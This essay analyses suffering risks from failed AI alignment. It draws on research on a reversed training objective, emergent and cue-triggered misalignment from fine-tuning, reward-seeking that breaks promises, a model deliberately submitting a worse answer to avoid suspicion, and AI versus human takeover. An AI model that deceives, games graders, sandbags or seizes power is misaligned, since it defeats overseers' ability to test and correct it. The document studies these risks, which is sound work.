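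Memory that detects and corrects errors would protect against those caused by cosmic rays. Human mistakes are a little more worrying (Tomasik remembers getting physics problems right except for a minus sign), but several teams could specify the goal independently and compare results. Sign errors have occurred in real training runs, but an AI that does the reverse of what its builders wanted should be easy to catch in testing. The dangerous errors are those that arise after deployment or affect only situations the tests left out.

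### Good values with bad reasoning

Gloor's "black swans" are AIs that care about minds in the right way but have flaws in other parts of their design, such as their priors (the probabilities they start from before seeing evidence), their ontology (the categories they use to describe the world) or their decision theory (the rule they use to turn beliefs and goals into choices). He expects such AIs to act in unfortunate and unpredictable ways, but gives no worked example.

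An AI's ontology could go wrong by having no place for feelings in silicon. The AI would then treat its biological population with great kindness and run its digital workers like machinery. Its priors could also go wrong. In Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), the interviewer Lucas Perry brings up a well-known puzzle in which a stranger demands a million dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate 10⁴⁰ suffering minds. Perry thinks the threat is too unlikely to bother with. But an AI that gave it a probability of one in 10³⁰ and multiplied that by the number of minds would expect 10¹⁰ suffering minds, more than the number of people alive today. It would pay the stranger, and anyone else who made the same threat. A paperclip maximizer with the same flaw would give in to threats against paperclips, which would not involve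 any suffering.

This part of N is the hardest to estimate, because reasoning flaws don't consistently push outcomes in one direction. An AI with good values will try to form accurate beliefs, so it will correct ordinary mistakes as evidence comes in. It may not correct its priors or its decision theory, since it uses them to judge the evidence. But an AI that reasons badly enough to ruin a universe may also be bad at taking control of one, which would lower R.

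### Threats against an AI that cares

Threats to make others suffer could work against a nearly controlled AI, though they wouldn't influence a paperclip maximizer. Suppose an AI controls valuable resources and has learned human preferences by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what people want from their behavior. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann points out that a rival could threaten to do whatever most effectively violates those preferences, such as killing people. Yudkowsky likewise says that the most effective threat against an AI that holds V is to create the worst possible state according to V.

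Most of the harm comes from threats that fail to make the AI give in. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market but Alice runs no adverts. If it refuses and she goes ahead, she wastes her money and Bob is worse off. The expected suffering from a threat is therefore the harm threatened, multiplied by the chance that the AI refuses and by the chance that the other side then carries out the threat. Giving in avoids the immediate harm but makes the extortionist richer.

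Threats are a weaker reason to fear near misses in particular than they may seem. A fully controlled AI with humane goals would want to avoid the same outcomes as a nearly controlled one, so extortion raises C as well as N. Extortion makes near misses worse than successes only if the flaw also weakens the AI's defences, as a bad decision theory might. It also requires a second powerful agent, which may never exist.

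Surrogate goals may also offer a defence against threats. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky thought of something similar independently. The builders give the AI an extra goal whose violation harms nobody. In Baumann's example, the goal is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If the AI gives this goal as much weight as human lives, a rival can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening people. The AI might still hand over resources, but if bargaining fails, the rival makes the sphere rather than hurting anyone.

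Yudkowsky's version of the decoy is a piece of paper with a particular number written on it. It was also meant to protect against SignFlip, since a reversed AI would cover the universe in harmless paper. He thinks the simple version fails because the AI would realise that anyone making such paper was doing so only because its goals single the paper out, and would then leave the decoy out of its next version. Baumann answers that the AI could also value keeping its goals unchanged. He adds that the problem seems not to arise for an AI that chooses the best overall policy in advance instead of the best action at each moment. Neither answer helps if the sign error affects only the part of the goal that describes human values and not the decoy.

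Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested surrogate goals in agents based on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly decoy threat to burn money, and checked whether an agent responded to both in the same way. Just explaining the idea to the model worked poorly. Further training worked much better, as did a procedure in which the model recognises the decoy threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and answers the translation without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The results are encouraging evidence that builders can install a decoy, but they don't show whether a superintelligent rival would believe in it and target it.

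### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik uses a calculation to show how a very unlikely sign error could outweigh all the good that comes from an AI opposing suffering. He measures suffering as a share of the most that the reachable universe could contain, and supposes that by default the future will contain one millionth of this maximum. An AI that opposes suffering can at best reduce that share to zero, but if a sign error makes it maximize suffering instead, the share rises to 1.

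Let p be the probability of a reversal. Expected suffering is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and opposing suffering does more harm than good whenever p is greater than one in a million.

The result depends on three simplifications. Write d for the default share of the maximum, f for the fraction of the default that a successful AI prevents, and k for the share of the maximum that a reversed AI produces. As long as d is much smaller than k, the break-even probability is roughly

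p ≈ f × d / k

and it moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Default share (d) | Fraction prevented by success (f) | Share produced by reversal (k) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| one millionth | all | all | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| one millionth | one tenth | all | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| one millionth | all | one thousandth | 1 in 1,000 |
| one thousandth | all | all | 1 in 1,000 |

Tomasik offers the default share only as an illustration. A low figure is reasonable if most future suffering is a side effect, because an AI should cause far less suffering incidentally than it could by trying. But we don't know enough about instrumental computation to say whether the share is closer to one millionth or one thousandth. Setting k to its maximum is also doubtful, because it assumes an AI that understands V completely, suffers no other damage from the error and meets no resistance before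 it has taken everything.

The most questionable step is attributing all of p to opposition to suffering. Classical and negative utilitarianism have the same worst outcome, and torment is also terrible by ordinary human values. If builders will aim at human values anyway, the risk of a reversal exists whether or not a few more people campaign against suffering, so the campaign is responsible only for the small amount it adds to p. The calculation using all of p applies instead to the choice between trying to give an AI human values and not trying.

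It also relies on a suffering-focused view. A classical utilitarian might score the best possible future at +1, the worst at −1 and the default near zero. An attempt that could lead only to the best or the worst future would then be worth making unless the chance of a reversal exceeded 50 percent. The threshold falls to one in a million only for someone who thinks the default could hardly be improved but could become enormously worse.

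Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive among people who might research these questions, but he is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI.

### Why a near miss might be milder

Tomasik also raises several of the best objections. An AI that builds misconfigured minds may still have absorbed enough of human values to avoid creating creatures that are eaten alive or tortured. A paperclip maximizer would simulate such creatures whenever doing so was useful. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Sotala said that many people try to avoid causing needless suffering, even though they accept some when it serves their goals, and he feared an AI with nothing like this empathy. A near-miss AI would probably have some of it.

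This could reverse the earlier result. Suppose a near-miss AI makes all its workers and simulations painless, but 1 percent of the minds it creates are chronically and mildly unhappy, with suffering a tenth as intense as that in the paperclip maximizer's computations. It would then cause 91 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.09 units of suffering, a fifth of the paperclip maximizer's 0.45. If every mind were severely depressed instead, the total would be hundreds of times higher. We can't tell which of these to expect if we know only that an AI narrowly missed.

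Tomasik also thinks many near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience and fill the universe with things that feel nothing. They would then create far fewer sentient beings than a successful AI, and perhaps less suffering. This is mainly a reason to think N could be below C. In the comparison with U, this possibility removes the extra term for created minds and leaves the suffering from instrumental computation.

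People might also notice the mistake and fix it. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Gloor listed as an open question whether corrigibility would reduce the risk of astronomical suffering. Corrigibility should help most with misconfigured minds. If the AI built a thousand creatures as a trial, psychologists could find out that they were depressed before it built a trillion. For this to work, the operators would have to recognise misery in an unfamiliar kind of mind, and look for it before the AI had spread out of reach.

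A reversed AI is harder to correct. Humans want to be able to stop a catastrophe, so an AI that minimises what humans value would have reason to stop them from doing so. Corrigibility would protect people only if it were separate from the part of the AI that the error reversed. Tomasik expects that such an AI would eventually fully understand what people had meant, but it might not care.

Tomasik worries somewhat less about changes in human values than about similar changes in an AI. One could picture a near-miss AI's values as human values plus random noise, and the values of future generations also drift. But humans share a biology that makes it hard to imagine most of them wanting as much suffering as possible, whereas an AI's values could move much further from ours. He makes an exception for religious beliefs that most of humanity deserves eternal torture, which show that human values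 can be very dangerous too.

### The typical near miss and the extreme one

People already cause near misses, and the ordinary ones are not especially terrible. Tomasik describes the Buddhist custom of mercy release, in which people buy captive animals to free them. Traders now trap animals to sell for release, keep them in bad conditions, and often recapture them afterward. This trade would not exist if people cared nothing for animals. Even so, Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering today than it causes.

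In another of his examples, Anthony persuades Briana to care about animals, and she concludes that the best way to spare them misery is to reduce the wilderness they live in. Anthony is horrified. The outcome is a near miss by Anthony's values, but it might reduce suffering, so a near miss isn't necessarily bad by a suffering-focused measure.

Typical near misses give no clear reason to put N above U. The minds these AIs create add suffering, the human values they retain reduce it, and either effect could be larger. Tomasik doesn't think it's obvious that near-miss AIs pose a greater total risk of suffering than paperclip maximizers. He says their risk might be greater because of a small subset of near misses, made up of SignFlip and more realistic AIs that resemble it. He leaves open what the realistic ones would look like.

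Suppose an uncontrolled AI causes 1 unit of suffering on average and a typical near miss causes 0.8. If a reversal causes a million units and happens in a fraction t of near misses, then

N ≈ 0.8 + 1,000,000 × t.

N is greater than U if t is above one in five million. If t is one in a thousand, N is about 1,000. If t is one in a billion, the extreme cases add 0.001, so whether N exceeds U depends on the typical near miss.

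Yudkowsky considers catastrophes of this kind a much smaller target than ordinary extinction, because an AI has to single out particular terrible outcomes to cause them. The Center on Long-Term Risk judges the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction, citing the lack of direct evidence for them and the reasons most intelligent agents have to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. Both arguments support a low t, but neither is precise enough to show whether it is nearer to one in a thousand or one in a billion.

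We can't estimate t directly from experience. Being 95 percent confident that an event happens less than once in a million trials requires about three million independent trials in which it never happens, and nobody will build that many superintelligences. Any estimate has to come from what we know about the errors people make when they build AI, how often those errors reverse a goal, and how often someone catches them in time.

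## Checking the estimates against how trained models fail

In 2019, a programming mistake at OpenAI reversed a language model's goal during training, much as the cosmic ray does in Tomasik's SignFlip. Researchers have since found that a model can also start behaving maliciously without a sign error. Other models show no malicious behavior and do whatever is likely to earn a high score. These cases give some idea of which failures are common and which are rare.

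### The 2019 sign error

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. People looked at four continuations at a time and picked the best, and the team trained a *reward model* to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then pushed GPT-2 towards text that the reward model rated highly. A model that pursues only the rating soon stops writing coherent English, so the team also penalised it for moving away from the original model. For an opening x and a continuation y, the training maximised

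R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here r is the predicted rating, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A change to the code then flipped two signs. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the penalty. The formula suggests why the second flip mattered. If the whole of R is reversed, the training maximises −r + β log(π/ρ), which favours text that the original model would never write. Flipping the penalty inside R as well cancels that effect:

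−(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

Training then pushed the model toward the worst possible rating while still penalizing bad English. Ziegler and colleagues give the ideal solution to the original problem, in which the probability of a continuation is proportional to ρ·e^(r/β). Reversing only the rating, r, changes this to ρ·e^(−r/β). The text stays fluent because the original model's probability, ρ, is still a factor.

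The raters' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed only after the run finished. OpenAI suggested that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers can pull to stop the production line, could have allowed any of the raters to halt the training.

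*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum post prompted by this incident, describes an earlier impression that outcomes worse than death would take "some form of negative miracle". The incident makes that harder to believe about the reversal itself, since it took only a routine code change and the model still wrote fluent English. But the model produced obscene text rather than suffering, because a reversed model pursues whatever was rated lowest. GPT-2's reward model, unlike Tomasik's V, did not rank every possible future correctly. The mistake was also obvious as soon as anyone looked.

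The fraction t of near misses that end in a successful reversal is the product of three probabilities: that a sign error happens, that the AI's competence survives it, and that nobody notices until it is too late to correct the AI. The 2019 case suggests that competence can easily survive. It is much weaker evidence of how common sign errors are, since we would also need to know how many training runs had none. If the probabilities were one in 1,000, one in 10 and one in 1,000, t would be one in ten million. In the earlier illustration, where an uncontrolled AI causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss would then cause about 0.9 units. If one reversal in 100 escaped notice instead of one in 1,000, it would cause 1.8 units, so the ranking can depend on how well developers check their work.

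### Narrow training that produces broad ill will

The best candidate so far for a realistic counterpart to SignFlip comes from *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes but didn't warn the user about them. When they asked the new model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed willingness to kill humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A model trained on secure code did not show it, and apparently neither did a model trained on conversations in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Since the educational examples also contained faulty code, this suggested that the harm came from learning to deceive a user.

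The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Bad advice on any of these subjects had this effect, and good advice did not. For example, a model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously absurd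 advice.

Wang and colleagues then looked for an explanation inside the models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable themes. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten with the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

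Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it reads. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to slip security holes into someone's code, so training on such code strengthens the malicious character, including its other traits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature caused a model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

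A reinforcement learning experiment gives further support. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward is a number, which carries far too little information to describe an evil character, so the model probably contained one already.

Yudkowsky warned that an AI that serves human values can be close to one that opposes them. Training on human writing seems to create this closeness even if nobody tries to write the values down. A careless developer's model is trained on the same writing about villains as the model of a developer who nearly succeeds, so it carries the danger too. If it turned malicious, it would count as an uncontrolled AI, so malicious personas can raise U as well as N.

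A villain also differs from a reversed V. Stories about villains are mostly about power and revenge, and a villain who ruled a galaxy might torment enemies without trying to maximise suffering. Suppose an AI villain caused 1,000 units of suffering, a thousandth of what a full reversal causes in the earlier illustration. Near misses would then be worse than uncontrolled AI if more than one in 5,000 of them produced such a villain and uncontrolled AIs never did. A full reversal would have the same effect if it happened in more than one near miss in five million, but it may be much less likely than a villain.

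### How far the finding holds

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Larger models were generally more susceptible, which would be worrying if the trend continued.

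Other training data has produced large effects in smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, versions of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen trained on narrow sets of text gave misaligned answers 18 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a coding version trained on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports no clear relationship between model size and misalignment across eight models and thirteen datasets. We therefore can't extrapolate from model size to superintelligence with any confidence.

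The effect can be easy to remove or prevent. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein prevented misalignment in five of the seven affected runs by stopping training earlier, while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the coding task. This was possible because the models had usually learned most of the task before they became misaligned.

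Some apparent cures depend on irrelevant details, though. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure models almost immediately, but largely because of differences in answer length. Once the researchers removed those differences, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers tried to suppress the internal features responsible for misalignment during training, but misalignment returned with longer training, partly through other features in the same layer.

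A more serious problem is that a model that seems cured may still be malicious in some situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, including one from a person bored on a road trip. When the person was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned.

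They found the same pattern with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. But the rate rose to 25 percent when they told it to put its answers in a template that looked like Python code. Following the bad training with 10,000 helpful conversations did not fully solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data from Betley's original experiment also became misaligned when the test questions contained cues from the training.

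These remedies still reduced misalignment, often even when the cues were present, so they are worth using. But the argument that testing would catch a reversed AI is weaker than it looks. The fish-recipe model would have passed any test that didn't mention the sea, unlike the 2019 model, which failed every time it wrote something.

### Looking for cruelty

Emergent misalignment includes lying, seeking power and giving dangerous advice. A paperclip maximizer might do all of these without wanting anyone to suffer. The comparison with near misses depends more on sadism (pleasure in others' suffering) and spite (a desire for others to be worse off, even when this brings no other benefit).

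The Center on Long-Term Risk, which collaborated on the original emergent misalignment paper, has made malicious personas a main topic of its experimental work. Its *A Case for Model Persona Research* gives sadism and spitefulness as examples of traits to prevent, and argues that if AIs end up misaligned, indifferent ones would be preferable to malicious ones. This is close to Gloor's concern about near misses, applied to the characters that language models imitate.

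The organisation has also planned ways to measure such traits. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* proposes tests for spite and training changes that would discourage it. One difficulty is that an AI may need to punish attackers to deter them, but rewarding it for punishment could make it vengeful. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes looking for properties of current systems that would make them more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict. Both documents are research plans, so they don't show how spiteful today's models are.

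Existing scores tend to mix cruelty with other bad behavior. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) includes instructions for rating how "evil" an answer is from 0 to 100, which mention manipulation and deception as well as malice, hatred and satisfaction from human pain. A cruel model and a merely deceitful one could both get high scores. Wang and colleagues likewise count malicious intent together with any encouragement of illegal or unethical actions.

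*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently, although deception increased especially consistently across models. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. A high misalignment rate is therefore poor evidence of sadism, because it can reflect any of these behaviours.

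Cruel answers do occur. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. After training on insecure code, the same model described making the person beg for their life before shooting them. The begging serves no purpose except cruelty. But betrayal followed by revenge is a very common story, and an answer like this may show only that the model is continuing such a story.

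*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tests whether a model will cause harm to protect its assigned goal, using eighteen harms of different severity. One of the mildest is threatening to reveal a minor embarrassing mistake, and one of the worst is disabling a hospital's patient-monitoring system for an hour. A model that caused such a harm would be behaving like an uncontrolled AI that treats people as obstacles, which it could do without wanting them to suffer.

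### Working for the grade

Ziegler and colleagues also had a much milder failure than the sign error. They wanted GPT-2 to write good summaries, but the raters were working quickly and tended to choose summaries that copied from the original. Training rewarded what the raters chose, so the model learned to copy, and for news articles it copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time. This was a near miss on what the researchers wanted, and it was harmless because the summaries were at least accurate.

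A more capable model can learn to work out what its grader will reward. This *reward-seeking* is hard to detect because a model that pursues high grades behaves just like a helpful one as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training.

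They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described the opposite. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The second copy should break the promise more often if the model follows the leadership's wishes, and the first copy should do so more often if it follows the grader.

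| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 also became more inclined to follow the grader's harmless style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

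The result is limited because these versions of o3 had no safety training and the tests covered mostly coding, where the pressure to score well is probably strongest. Some models also recognised the test and sided with the user because they inferred that this would satisfy the real grader. The test therefore understates how reward-seeking those models are.

Evidence from other models is similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that one of its models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests also look more like reckless pursuit of a task than malice.

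A reward-seeker has a goal its builders never intended, so by Gloor's definitions it would be an uncontrolled AI if it gained power. If it cared only about its own reward signal, its goal would also be satiable, which Gloor thought the worse kind for an uncontrolled AI. But the experiments don't show that reward is the final goal. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might also seek high grades to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal, which could be resource-hungry.

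Reward-seeking and malice are not completely separate either. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its "toxic persona" feature became more active. Schreiber and Goldstein mention other research in which training models to cheat led to emergent misalignment even though the training contained nothing harmful. A model that starts out seeking reward could therefore acquire a malicious persona.

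### From test answers to superintelligence

On this evidence, an advanced AI that fails is much more likely to be indifferent to people than to want them to suffer. Reward-seeking grew as a side effect of training meant to make o3 more capable, while the clearest cases of malice came from experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers. A full reversal of human values is even less likely. None of the experiments involved an AI that creates minds and gets them slightly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds would happen.

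These rates can't be used as estimates of t, because a model that gives malicious answers to 6 percent of questions does not have a 6 percent chance of filling a galaxy with torment. Clean results don't rule out rare disasters either, since 800 answers without a bad one are still compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4 percent. That is thousands of times the rate at which reversals would decide the earlier comparison.

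Anthropic cautions that its tests deliberately search for scenarios that make models fail, that the resulting frequencies are only rough, and that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. The reason for doubt is especially clear with a reward-seeker, because its good behaviour depends on a grader. We can't infer from that behaviour what it would do once nobody could grade it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that personas may matter less in more advanced systems. A perfectly rational AI's behaviour would follow from its goals, beliefs and decision theory, leaving no separate role for personality. Strong training pressure might also produce the same tendencies whatever persona a model started with. A superintelligence's character might also be too alien for human comparisons to be useful. The organisation still thinks personas are worth studying, because the first powerful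 systems may resemble today's and it sees few better subjects for experiments.

Resources also change an AI's incentives. A chatbot gives up nothing by writing a cruel sentence, but a superintelligence that used a planet for torment couldn't use it for anything else. That might restrain an AI with only a slight taste for cruelty. More resources could make an indifferent AI more dangerous, however. Today's models have no use for simulating billions of wounded animals, so a test can't reveal whether they would do it if the results were valuable and they had a galaxy's worth of computers.

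## Estimating what full control would bring, good and bad

When control succeeds completely, the AI does what its builders want, so the suffering it causes depends on what they want and what they overlook. The formula for near misses still applies, because a controlled AI also needs workers and simulations and may create minds for their own sake, but people decide how it treats those minds. Estimating C, the expected suffering from controlled AI, therefore mostly means judging who would give the instructions and what they would ask for.

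### How intended goals could cause suffering

Gloor worries that if the builders cared only about humans, their AI would ignore the suffering of "weird" or voiceless minds, such as suffering subroutines and the animals in simulations of the past. In the earlier model, an AI that made happy humans instead of paperclips, but cared about nothing else, would cause the same 0.45 units of incidental suffering as the paperclip maximizer. If the humans also wanted wildlife on their new planets, the suffering of wild animals would add to that.

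Current policy gives some reason to expect such indifference. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart reports that he and Ronen Bar analyzed intergovernmental AI frameworks and found that the frameworks systematically leave out animals' interests. The few that mention animals usually treat them as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem. This is only indirect evidence, since documents about today's technology are not instructions for a superintelligence, and people might extend their concern to animals once an AI helped them think it through.

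The builders might also want to punish people. Gloor imagines religious fundamentalists who build an AI to punish sinners. If such an AI tormented everyone alive today for a billion years, it would add about 8 × 10¹⁸ person-years of suffering, over a million times as many years as all humans have lived in total. But this would involve only about 8 billion minds, far fewer than the 10²⁵ that a single star might support. The suffering from punishment would be comparable to that in the largest scenarios only if the AI kept creating new offenders or copying the old ones.

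An AI with kind intentions can also cause suffering if it maximises happiness and refuses to compromise. Such an AI would prefer to avoid suffering, other things being equal, but Gloor points out that it could accept some suffering in order to create more happiness. If one way of colonising space causes some suffering but leaves more resources for happy minds, the AI will choose it, much as a paperclip maximizer would. Gloor guesses that the AI could prevent most of this suffering by forgoing perhaps 15 percent of its happy minds, or less. It could use algorithms less prone to suffering, or run fewer and coarser simulations.

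Judging by the earlier numbers, a strict maximiser would refuse. Giving up 15 percent of 91 units of happy minds would lose about 13.7 units. If that removed nine-tenths of the 0.45 units of suffering, it would prevent about 0.4 units. The exchange is worthwhile only to someone who weights a unit of suffering at least 34 times as heavily as a unit of happiness. Gloor's rough threshold for a downside-focused view is a weight of 100 or 1,000, so people with such views would want the AI to make the sacrifice and might offer something in return. This is one reason he recommends promoting cooperation between people with different values. If the AI actually has to give up only 1 percent, the required weight drops to about 2, and far more people would accept the exchange.

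Finally, the AI might hand out planets and galaxies without setting rules for their owners. Suppose one owner in 1,000 fills their territory with victims. The victims then take up 0.1 units out of the 100, and if their pain is ten times as intense as that of suffering computation, they add 1 unit of suffering. A rule against torture would prevent this and leave the owners free in most other ways. This may be the easiest of Gloor's problems to solve, as long as the builders think of the rule and the AI enforces it everywhere.

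### Ordinary values and misuse

In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran worry about an AI with values that most people now consider normal. It could expand factory farming, spread wild animals beyond Earth, optimise some measure that ignores suffering, or make current institutions permanent and so stop moral progress. They argue that giving AI our current values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment". They want policymakers to assess how AI systems affect suffering and to keep responsible humans in control.

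Of their scenarios, spreading wildlife is more plausible at a cosmic scale than factory farming. Factory farming exists mainly because it makes meat cheap, and an advanced civilisation could probably make meat more cheaply without animals. But many people value nature for itself. They might want forests and savannahs on other planets even if nobody needed them, and the animals there would starve and catch diseases as they do on Earth.

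Full control also makes an AI useful to people with worse intentions than its builders. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue that many current alignment techniques, and the improvements they foresee, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment could in principle avoid increasing this risk, but good governance will be essential in practice.

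C could depend heavily on rare, cruel rulers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 percent of controlled AIs follow humane instructions and cause 0.05 units of suffering each. Almost all the others follow indifferent instructions and cause 1 unit each, but one in 1,000 serves a ruler who causes 500 units by devoting half of all resources to victims whose pain is ten times as intense as usual. The average is then about 0.93 units, roughly twice the 0.45 from a paperclip maximizer, and more than half of it comes from the one case in 1,000. If only one controlled AI in 10,000 served such a ruler, the average would be about 0.48, nearly the same as for the paperclip maximizer.

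### Human takeover and AI takeover

The probability of a cruel ruler depends partly on how someone gains control. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, though he calls his work a rough research note. In Gloor's terms, the person has a controlled AI, while the AI that takes over for itself is uncontrolled or nearly controlled, depending on how much of its builders' values it has kept. Davidson expects it to keep quite a lot, so many of the AI takeovers he considers would involve nearly controlled AI.

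Davidson's main reason is that humans and AIs acquire their characters differently. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and people still sometimes profit from them. AI developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can monitor a model's actions and even its thinking much more closely than society can monitor a person. He finds today's models nicer, more patient and more honest than humans. He also thinks humans are more likely to do evil out of sadism or revenge, which he connects with s-risks. An AI with alien values would have no such motives. It would also be competent enough to avoid disastrous mistakes when handling threats, although a human ruler who took advice from an AI could avoid them too.

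But the comparison should be between the people and the AIs that would actually seize power, rather than the average person and the average AI. Davidson thinks both are likely to be worse than average. He also thinks we are much less certain about the values of future AIs than about human values, which makes this selection effect larger for AIs.

His graph of the problem shows two distributions of values and a cut-off below which someone seizes power. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average among those below a cut-off t is

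μ − σ × φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (t − μ)/σ.

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve below a. Suppose human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and the cut-off is −2. The average is then about −2.4 for humans who seize power and −3.6 for AIs that do, so AIs in power are worse on average than humans in power, even though AIs in general are better on average.

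Davidson then argues that a cut-off based on values is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for the law, property and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. Developers might give an AI good goals but fail to give it this respect. We can add this to the formula by multiplying its second term by ρ, the correlation between good values and willingness not to seize power. If ρ is 0.3 for AIs and 0.8 for humans, and the same shares of each seize power as before, the averages become −0.4 for AIs and −1.9 for humans, so the human takeover is now worse.

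Davidson expects people who seize the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous, which makes a high ρ for humans plausible. But he adds that such people often behave badly to gain an advantage, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better. Nobody has measured ρ for an AI capable of taking over, so the formula mainly shows what the disagreement is about.

### What the replies change

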